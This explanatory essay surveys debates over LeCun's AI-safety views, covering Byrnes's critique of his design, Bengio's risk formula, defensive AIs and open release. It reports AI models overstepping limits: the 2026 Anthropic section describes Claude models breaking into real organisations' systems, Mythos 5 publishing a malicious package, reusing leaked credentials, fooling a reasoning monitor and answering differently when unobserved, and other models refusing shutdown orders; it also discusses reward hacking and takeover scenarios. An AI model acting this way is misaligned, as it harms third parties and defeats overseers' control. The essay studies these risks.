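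Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like designs, examined these passages in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He argued that a machine that dislikes hunger, meaning a low battery, does better if it can recharge without anyone's permission. One that dislikes pain has a reason to get out of reach of people who might cause it, and a curious one has a reason to get away from people who might bore it. Deleting the selfish terms for hunger, pain and curiosity wouldn't solve the problem, Byrnes argued, because the machine may not learn without curiosity, and because even the wish to design a better solar cell makes control useful. He also argued that treating the machine kindly wouldn't be enough, since sociopaths feel hunger, pain and curiosity too, and kind treatment doesn't reliably make them treat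 others well.

So safety depends on the social terms, which LeCun had described in a few phrases. Byrnes tried to work out how engineers might build them. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether a person nearby is joyful, is praising the robot or is in pain. Engineers would combine the ratings into one score, train a neural network to predict it, freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes pointed out that a robot that strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin, delirious and grateful, might receive a nearly perfect score.

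Both the frozen network and the critic must generalise, the network from the labelled frames to unfamiliar scenes, and the critic from costs the robot has already met to plans unlike any it has tried. Any trained classifier can face unfamiliar inputs, but here the robot is searching for whatever scores best. In Byrnes's example, the robot discovers that it likes films of happy people, starts editing its own, and finds odd textures that score far higher than any real person would. The critic is open to the same kind of error, because a planner that considers enough strange plans will find some that the critic wrongly rates as excellent. This is Bengio's argument about loopholes, with the frozen network in place of *S*.

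One reader objected that LeCun's module would receive the world model's internal representations, not raw video. Byrnes granted that this might ease the first problem. But people would then have to label representations they can't easily read. These representations would also keep changing as the world model learned, while the module stayed fixed.

Byrnes acknowledged that he had largely made up the scheme he was criticising, and LeCun may have had a better one in mind. The critique shows that LeCun had no grounds in 2022 for calling his design safe, because the part on which safety depends didn't exist, but it doesn't prove that the design must fail. Byrnes also accepted that humans are evidence that a brain-like system can be kind, though he warned that kindness might require growing up in a human body among other humans.

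LeCun has kept to the same plan. In August 2025 Hinton proposed giving AI something like a mother's instinct to care for her child. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been saying for years, and that two of the guardrails to hard-wire were empathy and submission to humans. The two men agreed more closely on this than on almost anything else about AI risk. But neither had said what code would produce the instinct, and Byrnes's critique applies to both.

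In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), Roman Leventov proposed adding an "Altruism Controller" to LeCun's design. It would learn how much the social and selfish terms normally contribute to each kind of plan. For instance, saving battery power might rightly dominate a plan for moving an arm, while the happiness of people nearby should dominate a plan for the day. If selfish terms weighed unusually heavily in a plan, the controller would make the machine reconsider the plan or reconfigure its actor. Leventov conceded that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it. To handle unfamiliar cases, he wanted further modules to check each plan against human standards in ethics, science and other disciplines. Byrnes answered that he would have no idea what code to write for this, even if only one person's opinion counted. Leventov later wrote a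 longer proposal, which he summed up as "nothing particularly convincing".

Ivan Vendrov's *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022) gave a more favourable reading. Because the machine plans explicitly, using a model that only makes predictions, people who learned to interpret that model could see what the machine planned to do and block any plan that led to a catastrophe. This is an advantage over a network that turns inputs straight into actions. It depends on the modules staying separate, and Vendrov noted that training might blur them together. He also thought that nobody could tell in advance whether such a machine would be safe, so safety would come from heavy testing, as with self-driving cars. By the rule of thumb he cited, each extra nine of reliability costs ten times as much, so every developer would have to spend a thousand times as much to go from 99%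 to 99.999%.

### Whether it is too early to ask

LeCun also uses his fourth premise, that no design for human-level AI exists, as a reason to put off the question of safeguards. In 2019 he said that arguing about safeguards before anyone had "a hint of a beginning of a design" was like arguing about the sex of angels. He thinks people will test the technology once there is something to test. He told TIME that nobody in 1960 would have put a thousand people on an untested transatlantic jet.

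Bengio answered this argument in the first three questions of his 2023 FAQ. He agreed that current systems lacked fundamental pieces and that further obstacles might lie behind the visible ones, but pointed out that billions of dollars were going into removing those obstacles and that the speed of recent progress had surprised experts, including him. He wrote that AI, with more than 100 million people using ChatGPT, was well past the Wright brothers' stage. Governments also don't need to know a technology's exact form before they prepare for it. Rules on biological agents, for example, don't depend on which pathogen appears, and licensing, audits and tests of dangerous capabilities can be applied to almost any AI design. Laws and institutions take years to build, so governments that wait for the design could finish too late.

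The FAQ also gives a formula that separates this dispute from the others. Let *A* be the probability that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build superhuman AI. Given that, let *B* be the probability that someone deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic, *C* the probability that someone makes one that is autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and *D* the probability that existing defences hold. The risk is then roughly *A* × (1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)) × (1 − *D*). A sceptic who set *A*, *B* and *C* at 10% each and *D* at 90% would get 0.19%. LeCun can therefore reach a low figure if he is fairly confident on every point, even if he is certain of none. But the argument that discussion is premature affects only *A*, and only for the next ten years.

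It is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's own forecasts. In June 2023 he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, on whether AI research poses an existential threat. According to Byrnes's review, *Munk AI debate* (2023), Mitchell ruled out dangerous AI for the foreseeable future, but LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, though not through language models. If so, researchers need to work on its safeguards now, and LeCun's 2022 paper gave them something definite to work on.

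Byrnes thought that LeCun denied the risk because he expected people to solve the problem, whereas Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. An outsider may conclude that fires aren't much of a threat to modern cities because they seldom spread, but they seldom spread partly because the fire chief thinks about them constantly. Byrnes's explanation is the most charitable account of LeCun's position, and it makes the dispute partly about wording. The disagreement becomes substantive when LeCun calls worry about the risk destructive, because his forecast that people will solve the problem depends on somebody working on it.

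LeCun made his forecast most plainly in a 2023 argument on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligent AI. LeCun wrote that, at worst, people wouldn't find a good way to make such systems safe and so wouldn't deploy them. He again offered corporate law as proof that people can govern superhuman entities. Yudkowsky doubted that companies are superhuman in the relevant sense. He said Meta's employees could overrun a lone defender if everyone had spears, but it wasn't clear that all of them together surpassed the mathematician John von Neumann "for brilliance in every dimension". The relevant disagreement is over how much warning developers would get and whether they would act on it. LeCun expected clear warnings because he thought a sudden leap in capability was "utterly impossible".

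Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) names a related mistake, which is to argue that because the future is completely uncertain, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a vast alien ship approaching, nobody would know what to expect, but that would be no reason to relax. Alexander was writing about Tyler Cowen, not LeCun, and LeCun's argument is better than the one Alexander attacked. LeCun makes a factual claim about engineering, that people will learn what they need to know before they have to decide. He commits the fallacy only if he treats the lack of a design as itself a reason to think the risk is negligible.

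### The 2026 incidents at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provided some evidence on whether developers notice danger and stop. On 30 July it disclosed that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. It found a fourth in August. All four happened during hacking exercises that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model, and that an outside partner had built. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test environment had left the connection open.

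The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, the model uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer evidence that it was real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

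Much of this supports LeCun's side. The missing safeguard was an ordinary one, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. The models stuck to their assigned tasks and didn't try to hide what they had done. The company paused its hacking tests and some of its training, added monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen, and brought in METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, to investigate independently. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

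But competent designers had made the kind of mistake that LeCun says only incompetent ones would make. They had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had then relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The models' training should have been another layer, but it failed too. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks, which reward cheating, were part of the cause. That spring it had flagged more than 10% of the tasks in its training mix, but human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms.

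The incidents also fit Bengio's account of *G* and *S*. Anthropic noted that when a target is offline or a task can't be completed, AI agents often look for another way to succeed, which makes them more likely to leave the permitted area. It now asks its partners to check that every exercise has a solution. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second is only a description, and a model that discovers it does have access breaks no rule by using it.

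LeCun's method of correction depends on noticing mistakes, and in these incidents the warnings came late. The fourth incident happened in January, and nobody noticed it for about seven months. Tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and Anthropic began searching in July only because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. Anthropic first described the episodes as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that diagnosis and also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. One of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would still have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to also conclude that nothing was real. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 about the harm it might have done, it admitted the harm more readily if they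 said that no outside observer would see the answer.

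## Whether defensive AIs and open release would protect people

LeCun doesn't expect every safeguard to hold. If someone builds a dangerous AI, by mistake or on purpose, he expects people with well-behaved AIs to stop it. In a January 2024 interview with TIME, he described this as "my good AI against your bad AI" and argued that the good side would stay ahead if developers opened up the technology as widely as possible. He often makes these two claims together, but either could be true without the other. A government could build defensive AIs and keep them secret, and a company could openly release a model that doesn't help protect anyone.

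### The specialised defender

LeCun described a defensive AI in a February 2016 Facebook post that he labelled "not being really serious". He wrote that people could already build machines that beat humans at narrow tasks, such as a $30 toy that plays chess. So if somebody built a malevolent general AI, others could build a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. He argued that with the same computing power, the narrow AI would win because it could devote everything to that goal, while its opponent would also be trying to take over the world.

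Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, assumed the joke label covered this proposal and answered only the rest of the post. Muehlhauser had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk. He agreed with LeCun that any danger was probably decades away, and said people on his side had always said so. He also said that he knew of nobody who feared a malevolent AI, and that the worry was about instrumental goals. He quoted Russell's observation that when a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values.

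Russell's observation also applies to LeCun's defender. A machine whose only objective is to destroy another AI gives no weight to hospitals or the power supply. If the rogue AI had copied itself into hundreds of data centres, cutting power to whole countries might be the surest way to stop it. The defender therefore needs its own safeguards, which prevent it from devoting everything to one goal.

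By 2019 LeCun was making the claim in earnest, writing in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that a machine designed solely to neutralise an evil superintelligent one "will win every time" if it has similar computing resources. Zador suggested protector robots at least as well armed as the robots they guarded against. Russell called this thinking terrifying and said he supposed the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio took the proposal to mean that the defenders would carry weapons and could be misaligned as well. LeCun answered that they would be like police, not soldiers, and would have jurisdiction only over AIs.

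But a limit on jurisdiction is itself a safeguard, so it can't be the remedy for safeguards that fail. Bengio agrees that AIs could help fight rogue AIs, but he thinks this probably requires safe and aligned AI first, as Byrnes also argues. Two results from 2026 show how a defensive AI could fail. In the University of California experiments, models disobeyed orders that would have shut down another AI, and a police AI would have to obey such orders. The Anthropic monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning came to share the model's mistaken belief that nothing was real. LeCun could reply that these were language models, which he considers uncontrollable, but nobody has yet built the kind of defender he has in mind.

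LeCun's evidence that specialised machines beat general ones came from tasks with a fixed goal, such as chess. A rogue AI wouldn't be limited to one task. It could hack, persuade people, earn money or design a pathogen. To stop it, a defender would have to understand all of these, so the defender would also be a general AI. The AIs that broke into outside organisations in 2026 were general-purpose models.

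LeCun's claim also assumes that the defending AI and the attacking AI have similar resources. Bengio worries most about someone finding a better algorithm, running it on the huge computers that already exist, and getting a system so far ahead of every other that no defender would match it at first. He compares such a system to dynamite and wants a trained committee, not one person, to decide what to ask of it.

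LeCun doubts that anyone could get so far ahead. In his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he said that others had reproduced AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, within three months. He added that employees carry ideas from one company to the next, and that merely knowing something is possible encourages others to try it. He is probably right that no lead would last long. But Bengio thinks that AIs able to do AI research might go from human level to superintelligence within months, in which case a three-month lead could be enough to get that far ahead.

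### Whether attack is easier than defence

A well-aligned defender with equal resources could still lose if attacking is easier than defending. In LeCun's best example, defence has the advantage. When Fridman asked him about an AI persuasive enough to control people's minds, LeCun replied that it would have to get past each person's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would treat its messages as spam. This is plausible because the assistant would see every message before its owner did.

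Bengio's main counterexample in 2024 was bioweapons, which no AI assistant can filter out. An attacker can develop them in secret and release them all at once, before defenders have a cure. He and LeCun agree that armies rarely use bioweapons because an attacker can't be sure of protecting its own side. LeCun finds this reassuring, but Bengio points out that a rogue AI wouldn't face this risk, since germs don't infect machines.

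LeCun argues more convincingly that making a weapon takes practical skill that no set of instructions can supply. He told Fridman that even 50 experienced engineers would blow up a dozen rocket engines before they got one to work. An AI without a body would need people to do this kind of work. Bengio thinks it could hire organised criminals, who might carry out well-paid tasks without knowing who was paying.

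In 2026 LeCun said that the "good guys" were certainly ahead of the bad guys, and he named greater numbers as one possible advantage. Greater numbers may help less than he thinks. If defenders stop 99% of attacks, attackers who make 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Defenders can learn from a stolen database and do better next time, but they may not get another chance after a pandemic.

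### The risk formula

Bengio calculates the risk as *A* × (1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)) × (1 − *D*), so it depends heavily on *D*, the probability that existing defences hold. *A* is again the chance that superhuman AI becomes affordable within ten years. If it does, *B* is the chance that someone deliberately misuses it, and *C* is the chance that someone makes a misaligned one. Bengio defines all four on the assumption that regulation and society don't change in relevant ways.

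Suppose that *A*, *B* and *C* are all 0.5, values used only for illustration because Bengio asks readers to supply their own. If *B* and *C* are independent, the middle term is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the chance that a dangerous AI appears is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The rest of the calculation depends on *D*.

| *D* | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.75% |
| 0.9 | 3.75% |
| 0.99 | 0.375% |

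With these inputs, *D* must exceed 99.7% to bring the risk below 0.1%. LeCun would presumably choose lower values for the other terms. But anyone who thinks dangerous AIs are fairly likely to appear and still calls the risk negligible has to be almost certain that the defences will work.

However, *D* covers only existing defences, and LeCun is counting on future ones. One reader of Bengio's argument objected that a rogue AI would have to defeat a humanity aided by other superhuman or nearly superhuman AIs, not the humanity of 2023. The reader suggested three reasons Bengio's conclusion could still hold. Alignment might be so hard that nobody can build a trustworthy defender. Destroying the world might take less intelligence than protecting it, so attackers would be ready before defenders. Or careful developers might hold back while careless ones went ahead.

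The objection is right about the formula but less fair to Bengio's wider argument. His answers to questions 6, 7 and 20 of the FAQ all discuss using safe AIs against rogue ones. In answer 20 he suggests that an international organisation could build a safe AI for this purpose, though he doesn't want to rely on that defence alone.

### LeCun's case for open release

LeCun supports open release mainly because he wants there to be many different AI assistants, a reason that has little to do with rogue AIs. He expects people to get nearly all their information through these assistants. He told Fridman that no AI can be unbiased, because people disagree about what counts as bias, so the world needs a variety of assistants for the same reason it needs a diverse press. Most countries and companies can't train a leading model, but they can adapt one that somebody else has published. If governments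 kept AI "under lock and key" for security reasons, he said, a few companies would control what everyone reads, and he considers this a much bigger danger than any other.

He also thinks openness makes AI safer. According to Benzinga's *Here's Why Meta's Chief AI Scientist Is Not Worried*, he told Wired that when many people contribute to an open platform, progress is faster and the resulting systems are more secure. He also compares AI to the printing press. He told Fridman that the Ottoman Empire banned printing in Arabic for 200 years, partly to protect its calligraphers, while in Europe printing led to two centuries of religious conflict but also to the Enlightenment.

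In June 2026 LeCun made the case again in a keynote at the United Nations, where he called restricting access to AI on security grounds "medieval obscurantism". He presented Project Tapestry, in which countries and institutions train a shared open model by exchanging parameters while keeping their data private. The next speaker, Sergio Gago of the software company Cloudera, gave an example of the dependence that LeCun fears, saying that Europeans had found the week before that they could not use the Fable and Mythos models.

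Bengio also fears concentrated power, but he doubts that open release is a good remedy, since few organisations can afford to train the most advanced systems. He would make those organisations share control with outside groups and give trusted researchers access to the code without letting them take it away. In his FAQ he says the most powerful AI should ideally belong to neutral international organisations, similar to a combination of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the physics laboratory CERN. This would require far more cooperation between governments than exists now, whereas a company can release a model whenever it likes.

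The claim that many people can inspect an open model also needs qualifying, because developers often publish only the parameters, billions of numbers that reveal little about the training data or how the model was trained. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) calls for fully open-source models instead, and Gago told the UN audience that publishing parameters isn't enough.

A more serious problem is that open release conflicts with LeCun's own plan for safeguards. At the UN he called language models "intrinsically unsafe", because users can always find a prompt that gets around their training. He said his own design would have guardrails that nobody could bypass this way. But anyone who has the code and the parameters can delete the guardrails from the objective and run the AI without them.

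### One malicious user

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), Bengio argues that because brains are biological machines, people could eventually build machines that learn as well as humans do. Such machines would then outdo humans, because they can copy themselves and pool what the copies learn. If people know how to build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals, they can also build one with dangerous goals. Once the method is public, a single person with the skill, the equipment and the wish to kill can do so. Bengio writes that people driven by hatred or psychosis already commit violence, but they are fairly rare and generally lack the means to cause a catastrophe, which a public method would give them. His FAQ mentions ChaosGPT, a program that somebody had already instructed, as a joke, to destroy humanity.

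The FAQ also says that reducing the number of people with access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. If each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a catastrophic instruction, the chance that at least one of them does so is 63% with a million people and 0.1% with a thousand.

LeCun replies that everyone else would have AIs too. When he compared them to police, TIME's interviewer objected that police have a monopoly on force, which they wouldn't have in a world of open AI. LeCun answered that Americans can buy guns anywhere, and said guns were a much bigger danger to them than AI. But a society can survive widespread gun ownership because each gunman can kill only a limited number of people. If one misused AI could kill millions, the good behavior of most owners would offer little protection.

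Hinton compares open release to spreading nuclear weapons. In November 2023 LeCun asked whether open source could have stopped Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films. "Let's open source nuclear weapons too," Hinton replied, according to Benzinga. Balakrishnan and McIntyre's *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says* reports that on another occasion he likened releasing big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain. The comparison assumes that the models are as dangerous as weapons, which LeCun denies. It also leaves out the models' benefits, such as their use in writing software and studying medicine.

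Bengio quotes Hinton's comparison in answer 19 of the FAQ but is more careful with it. He says AI is harder to control in one respect, because anyone can download software, while a nuclear bomb requires rare material and great expertise. But he accepted in 2024 that open release might still be doing more good than harm, because it let academics study the safety of models that weren't yet powerful enough to be catastrophic. He wanted elected governments, not chief executives, to decide when that had changed.

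### Misuse so far

Openly released models have already caused harm, though nothing close to a catastrophe. People have widely used offshoots of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make intimate images of real people without their consent (Princeton Engineering, 2024). When someone made nude images of Taylor Swift with a closed Microsoft model, the company quickly fixed the problem. No developer can do this for a model that users have already downloaded, and Bengio makes the same point about dangers discovered after release. Even so, the Princeton article favours cracking down on the platforms that distribute the images over regulating model releases.

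LeCun told TIME that a new RAND Corporation study had found that current AI systems didn't make it easier to come up with a bioweapon recipe, but he said future systems were "a different story". At the UN in 2026, he still said that language models almost never provide information that isn't in a textbook or library, except in coding and mathematics, an exception he repeated later in Seoul. Hacking depends on coding, so the exception covers the misuse that people worried about most that year.

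*Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) names two events that made the debate more urgent: the break-in at Hugging Face and a step that seemed to have closed much of the gap between open and closed models. The break-in partly supports LeCun, because the attacker was a closed OpenAI model and keeping its parameters secret didn't prevent the attack. It also supports Hinton, who told a conference in Las Vegas that AIs were doing things people hadn't intended (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*). If leading companies can't control their own models, their defensive AIs may be unreliable too.

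According to French Tech Journal, LeCun has accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open source illegal. Much of the industry also supports open models. In July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed an open letter in favour of them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). More than a hundred others had joined by that August, according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Anthropic didn't sign, but said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities. Alexander knew of no AI safety organisation that had made opposing open models central to its work.

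Alexander was neutral about open release. He estimated that the best open models were about six months behind the best closed ones, which would give people with closed models time to prepare for what the open ones could soon do. He expected criminals to use open models for hacking, perhaps causing billions of dollars in damage, and governments to ban the models in response. He thought bioterrorism would follow a similar course, because AI would make attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly. But he admitted that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. A ban would also come too late for models people had already downloaded, though it could stop the release of more capable ones. He didn't expect any warning from a superintelligent AI planning a takeover, because it would hide its intentions until it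 was ready.

LeCun told the UN audience that AIs able to break into secure systems contain "their own antidotes", because defenders can use them to find and fix weaknesses. He was dismissing developers who say that a model is too dangerous to release. But such an AI protects people only if defenders repair a weakness before an attacker exploits it. A developer can give defenders time to make repairs by letting them use the model six months before its release. If everyone gets it on the first day, attackers can start searching for weaknesses as soon as defenders do. For hacking, then, LeCun's argument for defensive AI is a reason to delay open release, though not to ban it.
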